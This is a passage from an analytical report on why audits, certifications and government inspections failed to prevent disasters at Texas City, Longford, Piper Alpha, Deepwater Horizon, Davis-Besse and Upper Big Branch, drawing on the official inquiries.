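BP set up the panel on the Board's recommendation. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) presents its findings on all five of the company's US refineries. James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, chaired the 11-member panel, which included specialists in process safety. The panel's terms of reference excluded the causes of the Texas City explosion, so it examined how BP managed and checked process safety in general.

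The panel concluded that BP did not have an effective process safety audit system. The panel was concerned about the auditors' qualifications, the scope of the audits, BP's reliance on internal auditors and the limited review of audit findings. The auditors mainly checked whether each refinery had the management systems that the law required. BP did not appear to use audits to find out whether those systems made its refineries as safe as it wanted, or how a refinery compared with the best in the industry.

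Audits also repeatedly found the same problems, especially overdue inspection and testing of equipment. The panel thought this suggested that managers were not finding and correcting the underlying causes. For example, a manager could close a finding about overdue inspections by completing them, but if the refinery had too few inspectors, others would be overdue by the next audit.

The panel also described how problems at one refinery disappeared from the reports that senior executives read. Staff at each level combined refinery figures with figures from elsewhere, so the formal reports that reached the head of refining and marketing no longer showed refineries separately. As a hypothetical example, if four refineries complete 95% of their safety actions on time and a fifth completes 60%, the average is 88%, which would worry few executives. The Board gives an example from 2004, when a report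 to BP's chief executive described real advances in safety and did not mention the three deaths at Texas City.

The combined figures may explain why BP's directors did not see the problems, but refining executives had other sources of information. The panel said only that executives either had not received warnings about particular refineries or had not responded to them effectively. The Board was more definite, reporting that two vice-presidents heard the main Telos findings at a presentation in February 2005, five weeks before the explosion.

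Unlike most inquiries, the panel also examined sites that had not had a disaster. It found material deficiencies in process safety at all five refineries, so knowing that BP's audits were weak would not have been enough to single out Texas City. That refinery's losses and equipment failures would have been more informative. Five refineries are too few to test whether audits or losses and failures predict disasters, and the other four were not necessarily safe. One of them, Toledo, had a fatal fire in 2022, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) discusses in connection with Texas City.

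BP had similar trouble with its pipelines in Alaska. Merritt summarised a review that BP commissioned from the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton after pipeline failures there in 2006. Internal auditors had told BP in 2004 to review its corrosion strategy, but the consultants found that it had not done so in any substantial way. They also found that staff had marked some corrective actions as complete without doing the work. Merritt cautioned that the Board had not checked these findings itself. If they are right, a company may learn little from its completion rate for corrective actions, even if it tracks the rate closely.

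### The explosion at Longford

Esso, a subsidiary of Exxon, processed natural gas at Longford for the Australian state of Victoria. Its Gas Plant 1 used warm oil to heat some of the equipment. On 25 September 1998 the oil stopped flowing. According to BTW Media, cold liquids then chilled equipment far below the temperatures it was designed for, and when warm oil returned, one of the chilled heat exchangers broke open.

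Steel normally bends or stretches before it breaks, but steel that is cold enough can crack suddenly, which engineers call brittle fracture. Warm oil increases the danger because it heats some parts of the metal before others, and the uneven expansion strains the cold steel. The operators were trying to restore normal conditions, but Esso had not trained them in this danger or given them suitable procedures.

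The escaping hydrocarbons caught fire, killing two workers and injuring eight. More fires and explosions followed, according to Spouge and Pitblado, who describe a mathematical model of the accident made for the official investigation. Victoria lost its gas supply for about two weeks. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* puts the cost at about A$1.3 billion, with 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses affected.

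Esso blamed its workers for the explosion. Marshall (1999), in *Sit-in at Esso gas plant after worker blamed for explosion*, reports that the company's final submission to the Royal Commission, the state's public inquiry, singled out James Ward, who was running the control panel that day. His fellow operators staged a sit-in in protest. If Esso had taught Ward about the danger and he had ignored it, the explosion would be much weaker evidence about the company's management. The Commission rejected Esso's account and concluded that the ultimate cause was the company's failure to give its employees the knowledge they needed to deal with the events, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster*. Hearman (1999), in *Longford royal commission*, reports that it also found that Esso had breached Victoria's workplace safety law.

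### The audit before the explosion

Esso ran its plants under a detailed safety management system called the Operations Integrity Management System. About six months before the explosion, a team from Exxon assessed the system and concluded that Esso's staff understood it well and used it extensively. The Commission, however, called the system repetitive, circular and impenetrable, and said the accident showed that important parts were defective or that Esso had not put them into practice. If so, Exxon's team had overlooked serious faults.

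Esso had never carried out a hazard and operability study on Gas Plant 1, which was much stronger evidence of such faults than the accident itself. In such a study, engineers and operators work through a plant section by section, asking what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a temperature fell too low. Exxon's internal investigators accepted that a study might have identified the low-temperature hazard, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999).

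A hazard study might still have missed the danger at Longford, since the teams at Texas City used the same method three times and missed the danger of overfilling the tower. But although an auditor needs experience to judge whether a hazard study is any good, they can find out whether one exists just by asking for the document. Exxon's team either didn't ask for it or didn't think its absence was serious enough to change their conclusion.

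A reorganisation at Longford would have been harder for auditors to assess. Clarke (2000), in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998*, notes that the plant's engineers moved to Melbourne in 1992 and that the operators' role changed over the following years. Esso had a procedure for reviewing the safety of changes but did not apply it to organisational changes. BP generally did not review organisational changes at Texas City either, where there were five plant managers between 2001 and 2003. An auditor who samples the files on past changes will miss any change that has no file.

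The best-known analysis of Longford is *Lessons from Longford* by Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who gave expert evidence to the Commission. Hopkins lists deficient auditing among the company's failures, along with missed warning signs, poor communication, too little attention to hazards and a failure to learn from experience. He sees the audit as part of a wider pattern in which senior managers heard good news but not bad. On this view, senior managers should question an audit whose report contains only praise.

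In its analysis of Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board cited Hopkins's argument that someone in an organisation usually knows about the failures that lead to a disaster, but decision-makers either don't hear of them or don't act.

### Comparing the two audits

Texas City was mainly a case of auditors finding problems that nobody fixed. At Longford, auditors examined the management of hazards but missed a basic gap. Neither case fits its description perfectly. At Texas City, BP's auditors also missed the particular danger in the unit that exploded, and staff had ticked off startup steps they had not completed, which is a mild form of concealment.

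Exxon's favourable assessment of Longford would have misled an insurer trying to forecast accidents, whereas BP's reports on Texas City would have helped. But the insurer would have needed to read the reports' findings rather than rely on what managers said about the audits. Six days before the Texas City explosion, the refinery's leader told his supervisors that BP's refining executives had high praise for the site's auditing process.

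The two cases give mixed support to the common advice to use independent auditors. Internal auditors gave the false reassurance at Longford, which supports the Baker panel's concern about relying on them. But the 2003 auditors at Texas City also worked for the company, and they told its managers plainly that the equipment was in poor condition. Outside auditors might have found more, but they would have reported to the same managers.

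## Offshore disasters: Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon

At Texas City and Longford, the companies audited their own plants. Offshore, government inspectors, certification bodies and customers also check installations. All of them checked the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the sixteen months before it exploded in 2010. Their results differed so much that the rig's owner had a full set of valid certificates while its customer had a long list of serious faults. Britain had already made audits part of its offshore safety law in response to the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea.

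### How the permit system failed on Piper Alpha

Operators use a permit-to-work system to stop one group of workers from starting equipment that another group has taken apart. Before a job begins, a supervisor signs a permit that describes the work and lists the valves and switches that must stay closed or off. When the job ends, or stops for the night, the workers return the permit. Nobody should run the equipment until someone has checked its condition and signed off the permit.

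On 6 July 1988, day-shift workers on Piper Alpha removed a safety valve from one of two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. They fitted a metal plate over the opening and left the job unfinished. That evening the other pump stopped, and the night shift tried to restart the first one without knowing that its valve was missing. Condensate escaped around the plate and exploded. BTW Media lists these weaknesses in the permit system: poor display of permits, no reliable cross-referencing between related jobs, and poor handover between shifts. The disaster killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers.

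Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, accepted this account only on the balance of probabilities. Little physical evidence remained, and none of the platform's senior managers survived, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin. The evidence about everyday use of permits was stronger because most of the survivors testified.

### What the checks on Piper Alpha missed

Cullen found that workers and supervisors regularly ignored parts of the written permit procedure. Occidental, the platform's operator, had safety staff on board to monitor permits and also carried out audits, but senior managers did not learn from either how badly the system was working. They heard of no problems and concluded that there were none. They had reason to be more suspicious, because a worker had died on the platform in September 1987 in an accident that exposed faults in permits and handovers,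 and Occidental had pleaded guilty to a safety offence.

An auditor can find missing signatures by reading old permits in an office, but has to be there at shift change to learn whether the day shift tells the night shift what equipment it has taken apart.

Government inspectors did no better. The Department of Energy, which then regulated offshore safety, sent an inspector to Piper Alpha in June 1988, weeks before the explosion, and he was satisfied with what he saw. Cullen judged the department's inspections too superficial to be much use as a test of safety because they had missed faults that were easy to find. He also called Occidental's attitude to major hazards "superficial", according to The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*.

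At least one group of auditors had given useful advice. Piper Alpha's fire pumps drew in seawater, which could endanger divers near the intakes, so staff switched the pumps to manual during diving work. Rose's *Why safety audits fail*, an article promoting audit software, reports that auditors in 1983 recommended leaving the pumps on automatic unless divers were within five metres of the intakes. Occidental did not adopt the recommendation. On the night of the explosion the pumps were on manual, and nobody could reach the controls to start them.

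Automatic pumps might not have saved many lives, because the oil and gas lines ruptured one after another and fed flames about 200 metres high. But the advice was easy to follow, and five years was ample time to do so. Piper Alpha therefore illustrates two of the ways a disaster can follow a passed audit. Checkers looked at the permit system and missed its faults, and auditors found the problem with the pumps but nobody fixed it.

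### The role Cullen gave to audits

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government and industry accepted all of them, according to FABIG's *HMSO CM 1310*. In his article *The public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster*, he called for a complete rewrite of offshore safety rules so that operators could design safety systems to suit each site. Each operator would submit a safety case, which identifies the major hazards on an installation and shows how the operator controls them, instead of mainly following detailed government requirements. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, would take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy.

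The safety case would also describe the operator's safety management system. Cullen wanted operators to audit regularly whether their staff followed that system. The regulator would review a selection of those audits and carry out others itself where it saw a need. It would also inspect installations to see whether the system was producing safe conditions.

Cullen therefore considered audits necessary but not sufficient. Inspectors would still have to look at the installation itself, because workers can ignore a permit procedure that looks sound on paper, as they did at Occidental.

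### Who checked Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas flowed up from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven people died, the rig sank two days later, and the well flowed into the sea for 87 days. Transocean owned and operated the rig, which BP had hired to drill the well.

Transocean had registered the rig in the Marshall Islands, whose government left inspecting the rig to two private organisations. ABS surveyed the structure and equipment, while DNV audited safety management. The US Coast Guard examined it once a year, and the Minerals Management Service, another federal agency, inspected drilling.

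The table lists checks on the rig and on Transocean's management from 2009 onwards. Most of the information comes from the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking*.

| Date | Who checked | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2009 | ABS | Structure above the waterline, watertight doors, pump and thruster rooms | Satisfactory |
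| 16 April 2009 | DNV | Transocean's safety management as a company | One breach of the standard: no evidence that Transocean had completed corrective work on another rig. Eight lesser observations |
| 27 May 2009 | ABS | Survey of the rig | No problems noted |
| 27 June 2009 | Coast Guard | Certificates, safety devices and emergency drills | No faults noted |
| July 2009 | Transocean | Internal performance audit | Doubt about who would manage work permits in an emergency |
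| 13–17 September 2009 | BP | Safety management, drilling equipment, maintenance and marine systems | 390 overdue maintenance jobs, representing 3,545 hours of work; failure of all three bilge pumps tested; no one able to say which alarms were disabled |
| 18 September 2009 | ABS | Survey of the rig | No problems noted |
| 14–18 December 2009 | ABS | Annual surveys of the rig | Oil leaks from both cranes, creating a fire hazard; corroded pipes; a generator engine that did not shut down when it lost oil pressure |
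| 17 December 2009 | ABS, for the Marshall Islands | Flag-state inspection | No deficiencies |
| 23 February 2010 | ABS | Follow-up to the December surveys | Cranes and some pipes repaired; generator shutdown still not working |
| 9–26 March 2010 | Lloyd's Register, for Transocean | Safety culture at Transocean's offices and on its rigs | 43.6% of participants afraid of reprisals after an incident or near miss |
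| 10–15 March 2010 | Transocean | Safety management at its corporate office | No breaches; emergency team not trained in its duties |
| 29 March 2010 | BP | Follow-up to the September audit | Many faults still unresolved |
| 1 April 2010 | Minerals Management Service | Drilling | No violations |
| 1–14 April 2010 | ModuSpec, for Transocean | Condition of the rig's equipment | Leaking seals on all eight thrusters; two watertight doors out of order; some blowout preventer parts last certified in 2000; hazardous electrical equipment in bad condition |
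| 21 April 2010 | DNV | Transocean's safety management as a company | Renewed endorsement of its certificate, while the rig was on fire |

The thrusters were propellers that held the rig in position above the well, and the bilge pumps removed water from the hull. The blowout preventer was a stack of valves on the seabed that could close the well in an emergency.

Energy Voice, citing New York Times reports, says that fear of reprisals was more common on Deepwater Horizon, at about 54%, than across the four rigs in the Lloyd's Register survey. It also says investigators listed at least 36 pieces of equipment in poor repair whose failure or misuse could lead to death, serious injury or environmental damage.

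### Why the results differed

The official inspections were clean and the certificates were valid, but audits by BP and ModuSpec found the most serious faults. The main exception is ABS, whose surveyors found many problems in December 2009. In the same week, however, an ABS inspector acting for the Marshall Islands reported no deficiencies.

Part of the explanation is that the companies put in more effort. BP sent five people for five days, and ModuSpec sent five people for 14 days. The Coast Guard's yearly examination of a foreign rig was much more limited than its inspection of an American one, because it relied on the flag state to do the fuller checks. The two companies' auditors were also trying to find out whether the equipment worked, whereas a Coast Guard officer could accept a valid certificate as evidence of sound safety management and look no further unless there was a clear reason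 to.

Payment may also have influenced the certifiers. The U.S. Coast Guard points out that owners pay the organisations that certify their vessels, which creates a potential conflict of interest. Transocean also paid ModuSpec, whose inspectors were still severe. But Transocean wanted a list of repairs from ModuSpec, whereas it needed its certificates to operate legally.

Several of the bodies relied on one another's work. The Marshall Islands required a survey of the rig's weight every five years, because engineers need to know the weight to judge the rig's stability. ABS issued a safety certificate without any evidence that Transocean had done a survey, and the Coast Guard relied on that certificate to issue its own. Someone who saw both certificates might have thought that two organisations had checked that the survey was done, when neither had.

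Information about a serious incident also failed to reach the people who needed it. In May 2008, workers removed a section of seawater pipe without securing the valves on the line. When someone opened one, water flooded part of the rig, and Transocean evacuated 77 people. As on Piper Alpha, one person had used a system that others had taken apart. ABS surveyed the repairs but apparently did not tell DNV, which was responsible for certifying safety management, and DNV took no corrective action. The ABS surveyor may have wrongly believed that the international safety management code did not apply to the rig.

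The Coast Guard concludes that no single organisation had all the evidence of the rig's problems, which together could have justified a finding of major failure in its safety management. This is easier to see after a disaster, when investigators have all the reports. Requiring auditors to read one another's findings may also be a fairly easy improvement.

### What happened to the findings

Transocean was slow to act on BP's audit findings. BP's auditors had advised it to overhaul important parts of the blowout preventer by the end of 2009, but the Coast Guard found no evidence that Transocean had done so before April 2010. Some faults from BP's previous audit, in 2008, also remained, although Transocean had reported them as fixed. BP had apparently not checked those reports, even though the Baker panel had warned in 2007 about how BP followed up audits of its own refineries.

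People may have died because Transocean did not follow one audit suggestion. The internal auditors who visited in July 2009 had asked why a senior member of the drilling crew managed the work permits, since he would have to go to the drill floor in an emergency. They suggested giving the job to officers on the bridge, but Transocean kept the old arrangement. When gas alarms sounded on 20 April, the officer on the bridge did not know that men were working in the mud pump room, so he did not call to warn them. The Coast Guard thinks he probably would have called if bridge officers had managed the permits. Nobody knows whether a warning would have given the men time to escape.

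Even a careful audit records only the conditions during the visit. In September, BP's auditors found that nobody could account for all the disabled alarms. In April, ModuSpec found no gas detectors switched off or faulty except those under repair. The explosion happened less than a week later, and the Coast Guard believes that some detectors may have been disabled or broken at the time.

### Would the audits have singled out this rig?

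Other Transocean rigs had faults similar to those BP's audit found on Deepwater Horizon, so the audit was a weaker warning than it seems in hindsight. In September 2009, auditors on Discoverer Clear Leader found about 650 overdue maintenance tasks, compared with 390 on Deepwater Horizon. On Development Driller II, 20 tasks on critical equipment were six months overdue. Neither rig had a disaster in spring 2010, and BP used both in its response to the Macondo spill, one to contain oil and the other to drill a relief well.

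These counts are only roughly comparable, because BP counted jobs more than thirty days overdue and the other auditors may have used a different cut-off. Even so, they show why an insurer could not have identified Deepwater Horizon from overdue maintenance alone. The backlog may still have raised the risk on every rig that had one.

### Did anyone examine the decisions about the well?

Most of the faults in the table affected the rig's ability to limit a fire, stay afloat or evacuate its crew. Neglected electrical equipment may have ignited the gas, although investigators could not identify the ignition source. None of these faults explains why gas entered the well.

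The Republic of the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator's *Deepwater Horizon Marine Casualty Investigation Report* (2011) attributes the loss of control to those in charge of the well, who departed from engineering standards and from the plan the Minerals Management Service had approved for temporarily closing the well, and did not react to several signs that they were losing control. The Marshall Islands had an interest in this conclusion because it places the cause in an area the country did not regulate. But the Coast Guard, which blames the Marshall Islands for weak oversight, agrees that the disaster began with the failure to prevent a blowout.

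The rig's safety certificate was based on the international code for mobile rigs, which has no requirements for drilling undersea wells or keeping them under control. ABS's surveyors could therefore have checked the rig against the code perfectly without learning anything about the Macondo well. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated drilling, reviewed the plan for closing the well, but approving a plan offers little protection if the people on the rig don't follow it.

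BP's auditors looked more closely at well control than the certifiers did. They examined the blowout preventer and found that contractors did not know BP's practices for drilling and well operations. But they could not have reviewed the decisions made at Macondo, because drilling there did not begin until October 2009, after their visit, and a BP engineer sent the procedures for the final tests to the rig on the morning of the explosion. Auditors could have checked earlier how BP and Transocean would handle such late changes. The Coast Guard found that the companies had no document linking their procedures for reviewing changes.

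Transocean had a more specific warning from another of its rigs, in the North Sea, where gas had entered the riser, the pipe between the rig and the well. The company lost 11 days of work and about £5.2 million. It issued an advisory on 14 April 2010, six days before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. According to the Coast Guard, a Transocean operations manager who was on board Deepwater Horizon during similar work had not actively passed the advisory on.

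Deepwater Horizon is thus mainly a case of a hazard that the audits did not cover. The auditors did, however, find serious faults in the rig's equipment, and the companies left many of them unrepaired.

### Transocean's reply

Transocean maintained throughout the investigation that the rig was safe, pointing out that all the required certificates were valid and that the Minerals Management Service had given the company a safety award in 2008. On the day of the explosion, BP and Transocean executives were on board to congratulate the crew on its safety and performance. Transocean's witnesses blamed the disaster on BP's drilling plan and procedures, and said Transocean had no input on the rig's safety.

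Transocean also defended its maintenance of the blowout preventer. Industry guidance called for inspection and certification every three to five years, but the company based maintenance on the equipment's condition and said this was better. The Coast Guard could not fully compare the two approaches because the manufacturer kept its maintenance guidelines confidential. Overdue certification is a reason for concern, but it does not establish that poor maintenance caused the device to fail.

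Transocean deserves some credit for commissioning reviews from Lloyd's Register and ModuSpec before the disaster. But the reviewers had given it strong evidence against its claim that the rig was safe. The certificates and the award did not address their findings.

DNV endorsed Transocean's certificate the day after the explosion and later defended the decision. It said that its auditors check management systems and do not investigate accidents, and that it had no objective evidence at the time that a failure in the safety management system was to blame. But an explosion is a strong reason to look again before confirming that management is sound, even though a well-managed company can have a disaster. DNV could have delayed the endorsement until it knew more.

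### Compulsory management systems in US waters

In October 2010, US regulators required offshore oil and gas operators to have safety and environmental management systems and to audit them at least every three years. A 2013 revision required an accredited outside auditor to lead each audit. The rules apply directly to operators such as BP, which must check that contractors such as Transocean have suitable safety practices.

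A National Research Council committee warned in 2012 that the regulator could not judge these systems by checking compliance alone. It recommended combining audits with inspections, performance measures and a way for workers to report concerns. In 2023, another National Academies committee concluded that the industry had become better at managing major risks in the Gulf since 2010, although progress was uneven.

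It is hard to say how much of that improvement came from audits. Regulators also tightened the rules on well design and blowout preventers, and companies built equipment to cap a well that is out of control. Disasters on the scale of Macondo are too rare for accident records to separate these effects.

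## Failures under close government inspection: Davis-Besse, Upper Big Branch and Pike River

Government inspectors had looked only briefly at Texas City and Deepwater Horizon before the disasters there, but serious failures have also occurred under closer inspection. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident in 2002, although the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every operating plant. Federal inspectors must also examine every underground coal mine in the United States in full at least four times a year, yet an explosion killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in 2010. Another 29 died that year at Pike River, a coal mine in New Zealand.

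### How acid ate into the reactor head at Davis-Besse

In a reactor like the one at Davis-Besse, water under high pressure cools the fuel. Operators dissolve boric acid in the water because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The fuel and water sit inside a steel vessel whose lid, called the head, is about 17 centimetres thick. Dozens of tubes for the control rods pass through the head. The tubes are made of a nickel alloy that can crack with age.

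When water leaks through a crack, it usually flashes to steam and leaves dry boric acid crystals, which do little harm. But in some conditions the acid stays liquid and concentrates on the hot steel. An industry study had found by 1987 that the acid could then eat away up to 10 centimetres of steel a year, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

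This went unnoticed at Davis-Besse for at least four years. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes how workers discovered the damage in March 2002. A cracked tube they had just machined for repair tipped sideways, though the steel around it should have held it in place. Next to the tube they found a hole the size of a pineapple. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the water, and it had bulged and showed signs of cracking.

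If the lining had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC made a preliminary estimate that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed. Davis-Besse was a precursor event rather than a disaster, but GAO called it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

### The signs that inspectors saw

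FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later estimated that the cracked tube had leaked at about a fortieth of the NRC's limit for leaks of unknown origin. The NRC allowed no leakage through the reactor vessel, but nobody knew that this leak came from there.

The effects were easier to see. Staff had seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the containment building before 1998, but they cleaned boric acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, sometimes clogged within a day. In 1999 a laboratory found fine rust particles in the filters and thought they probably came from a very small steam leak. A leaking relief valve was a plausible explanation, and FirstEnergy repaired it that year, but unexplained leakage afterwards was still at least two and a half times its earlier level.

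The NRC's inspectors knew about most of this. During a shutdown in spring 2000, one of the two inspectors based at the plant also learned of boric acid on the reactor head. He remembered it as white crystals, although the plant's records described red-brown deposits, a sign of corroding steel. He didn't tell his supervisor because he had given the plant's boric acid control programme a favourable review and trusted staff to deal with the problem.

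FirstEnergy's own auditors were even more reassuring, praising the plant's engineers for "noteworthy persistence" in ensuring the head was thoroughly clean. The auditors had relied on a written report and had not looked at the head, watched the cleaning or viewed the plant's videotapes. The cleaning had stopped after a day, partly to keep to the restart schedule, with some of the acid still on the head.

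### What the ratings showed

In April 2000 the NRC began to colour-code its assessments of nuclear plants. Green means acceptable performance and very low risk, while white, yellow and red mark increasingly serious problems. The colours depend on what inspectors find and on figures that companies report, such as leakage and unplanned changes in power. Davis-Besse received only green ratings until workers found the hole. The NRC had also considered FirstEnergy a good performer under the previous assessment system.

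*Rapid Regulator Response*, a commentary from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says that on the same day in April 2002 the NRC announced that Davis-Besse was among the country's best-performing plants and reported how badly the corrosion had reduced the plant's safety margins. The NRC later gave the damage a red finding, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Nuclear companies also rate one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded after Three Mile Island. Ideastream Public Media (2002) says INPO has quasi-regulatory authority and sends plant operators confidential reports on incidents. Its ratings are also confidential, so they are hard to test. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Davis Besse Assignment* (2006), a note to students, the nuclear engineer Andrew Kadak says INPO had given Davis-Besse a 1, its top rating,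 which he considers evidence that its evaluations were ineffective. Kadak cites no document for the rating, so the evidence that INPO was wrong about the plant is weaker than the evidence about the NRC.

The two bodies did not always agree. In 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen compared their assessments of 56 nuclear facilities, including Davis-Besse, and reported many disparities, according to a reply by Ivan Selin, then the NRC's chairman. Where the two disagreed about the same aspect of a plant, at least one must have been wrong, but they may often have assessed different aspects or made their assessments in different years.

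A good rating can also make later ratings less reliable. Because the NRC thought well of FirstEnergy, it carried out fewer inspections at Davis-Besse and asked fewer questions. Its regional managers were busy with plants they considered worse, and for much of 1997–2000 they had no senior project engineer assigned to Davis-Besse. The system introduced in 2000 also kept minor issues out of inspection reports, so the reports stopped mentioning the leakage, which was below the limit. Each good result had reduced the effort behind the next assessment, so several green assessments in a row were not independent confirmations.

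### What the investigations concluded

The NRC's task force concluded that the damage could have been prevented but wasn't because the NRC and the industry had not followed up on similar corrosion elsewhere, the plant's managers had not given safety problems enough attention, and the NRC had not put together what it already knew. The clogged filters, the rust and the unexplained leakage each revealed little alone, so inspectors would have had to consider them together.

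The plant's management had serious weaknesses too. The engineering staff fell from 218 to 123 between 1991 and 2001. For about ten years, mainly because of the cost, FirstEnergy put off a modification that would have made the head easier to inspect. Staff sometimes failed to record problems because the person who reported one often had to solve it.

GAO went further than the task force, saying that the NRC still had no adequate way to detect early signs of declining safety at a plant and did not directly assess safety culture, meaning the priority an organisation gives to safety in practice. The NRC (2004) complained that GAO's draft report did not give a balanced account of the NRC's actions. It argued that inspectors depend on companies for complete and accurate information, and that looking for early signs of decline would involve the regulator in managing the plants.

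The first argument has some force. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the head in autumn 2001, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. But by autumn 2001 the acid had been corroding the head for years, and the NRC had already seen the coolers, the filters and the leakage figures.

### How the hole was found

A different kind of assessment had identified Davis-Besse as a plant at risk of cracking. In early 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina discovered dangerous cracks in the tubes that pass through a reactor's head. The industry and the NRC then sorted the country's 69 reactors of this general type by whether they already had cracks and by how closely their operating time and temperature matched Oconee's. Twelve reactors, including Davis-Besse, either had cracks or were highly likely to develop them. The NRC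 asked their owners to inspect the tubes by the end of the year or explain why it was safe to wait.

FirstEnergy wanted to wait until spring 2002 to shut down Davis-Besse and inspect the reactor head. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, and the NRC's staff concluded in September 2001 that Davis-Besse failed four of five safety principles. The staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the NRC accepted a compromise date in mid-February. GAO criticised the agency for demanding direct proof of a leak, because it could get that proof only by shutting the plant down and inspecting the head.

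The engineers' ranking therefore gave a better warning than the colour code, although it predicted cracks and not the hole. The engineers based it on the metal's age and temperature, which are physical causes of cracking, and on failures at similar reactors. An insurer who knew that all six sister reactors had leaked would have had good reason to ignore Davis-Besse's green rating.

### Do nuclear ratings predict later performance?

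Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) compared employees' scores on a safety culture survey at 63 American nuclear sites with measures of plant performance. Sites with better scores tended to perform better on several measures at the time, but the relation with later performance was less clear.

This is modest support for surveys. A study of 63 sites has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.35 or stronger, so it could easily miss a weaker but useful one. The performance measures were also indicators such as unplanned shutdowns, which are at best precursors of a reactor accident. A correlation at a single point in time also doesn't show whether safety culture affected performance or the reverse, since employees at a plant with frequent breakdowns may well give its safety culture a low score.

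The NRC does not use such surveys in its routine oversight. After Davis-Besse, its commissioners told staff to rely on inspectors' observations instead. An NRC team reviewed 15 years of data on this approach and found it highly effective at identifying what had gone wrong at plants already in the worst performance category in which operation is still allowed (McKenna, 2023, *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review*). At plants with better ratings, inspectors could spot possible weaknesses in safety culture, but the NRC sometimes had trouble getting companies to act before the plants' ratings fell. A forecast is most valuable at this earlier stage, when managers can still prevent the decline.

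### The record at Upper Big Branch

Inspectors knew that Upper Big Branch was a dangerous mine. After the explosion, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal regulator, told President Obama that it had issued 515 citations and orders there in 2009 and 124 in early 2010. They covered hazards such as poor ventilation and accumulated coal dust. In 2009, inspectors also ordered miners out of parts of the mine 48 times, nearly 19 times the national rate, over serious violations that managers knew or should have known about.

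Those hazards were closely related to the explosion. According to MSHA, the coal-cutting machine probably struck sparks or hot streaks from sandstone on 5 April 2010 and ignited methane. The burning methane set off coal dust, which carried the explosion through the mine. Good ventilation dilutes methane, and mines spread crushed limestone to stop coal dust from igniting. *Upper Big Branch* (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011), a report for the state's governor, called the explosion a failure of basic coal mine safety practices.

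Massey Energy, the mine's owner, blamed a sudden inrush of natural gas. If that were right, the citations would have been less relevant to the disaster, but MSHA's investigators rejected the theory.

### Why the citations did not lead to stronger action

MSHA has a stricter regime for mines with a "pattern of violations". At these mines, inspectors who find another serious violation must order miners out of the affected area until managers fix the problem. These orders are costly enough to change a company's priorities. Upper Big Branch stayed out of the regime for three reasons.

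The Mine Safety and Health Administration gave a mine a warning and a chance to improve before finding that it had a pattern of violations. It warned Upper Big Branch in December 2007 that it might have such a pattern. Over the following months, the mine reduced its rate of serious violations by more than the required 30% and so avoided the finding. Violations then increased again.

Companies could also delay the process by contesting citations, because MSHA counted only final citations towards a pattern. Massey contested many of its citations. Appeals could take years, so a mine might have hundreds of recent citations but only a few that counted.

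The Labor Department's inspector general found that a computer error left Upper Big Branch off the list when MSHA screened mines for a potential pattern of violations in 2009. The mine would probably have received another warning rather than immediate sanctions, so it is uncertain whether the error led to any deaths. The inspector general also found that MSHA had never successfully placed a mine under pattern-of-violations sanctions in 32 years. In 2013 the agency abolished the warning stage and stopped waiting for citations to become final before acting on them.

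International Coal News reports that MSHA spent nearly two years reviewing its enforcement at Upper Big Branch and found that inspectors had overlooked some of the problems with coal dust and ventilation. An independent panel concluded that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it.

### Concealment from inspectors

Massey also hid violations. Power Magazine reports that security guards radioed the mine office when inspectors arrived, although advance notice of a federal mine inspection is illegal. Inspectors need time to travel from the entrance of a large mine to the coal face, so foremen underground could correct violations before the inspectors saw them. MSHA says the mine's head of security directed staff to give these warnings. A federal court convicted him of lying to investigators about the practice.

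Staff at Upper Big Branch also recorded some hazards only in a separate production book, although the law requires them to record hazards in an official examination book, which inspectors read. Keeping a second book was legal. But an MSHA official, Kevin Stricklin, gave three dates on which the production book listed safety problems that were missing from the official one, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA*. An inspector with access to both books could easily have checked whether staff were leaving hazards out of the official one.

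Managers also intimidated miners who might have spoken to inspectors, and failed to report several injuries. Inspectors therefore saw a somewhat safer mine than the one miners worked in. The citation record was alarming anyway, so the concealment probably hid particular hazards from the regulator more than it hid the overall danger. Concealment could do far more damage at a mine with fewer visible problems, where inspectors might see a clean official book and go elsewhere.

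### Methane and the reviews at Pike River

Pike River was a new coal mine on the west coast of New Zealand's South Island, behind schedule and short of money. In September 2010 it began cutting coal with jets of high-pressure water, a method that can release a lot of methane at once. On 19 November methane exploded, killing 29 of the 31 men underground.

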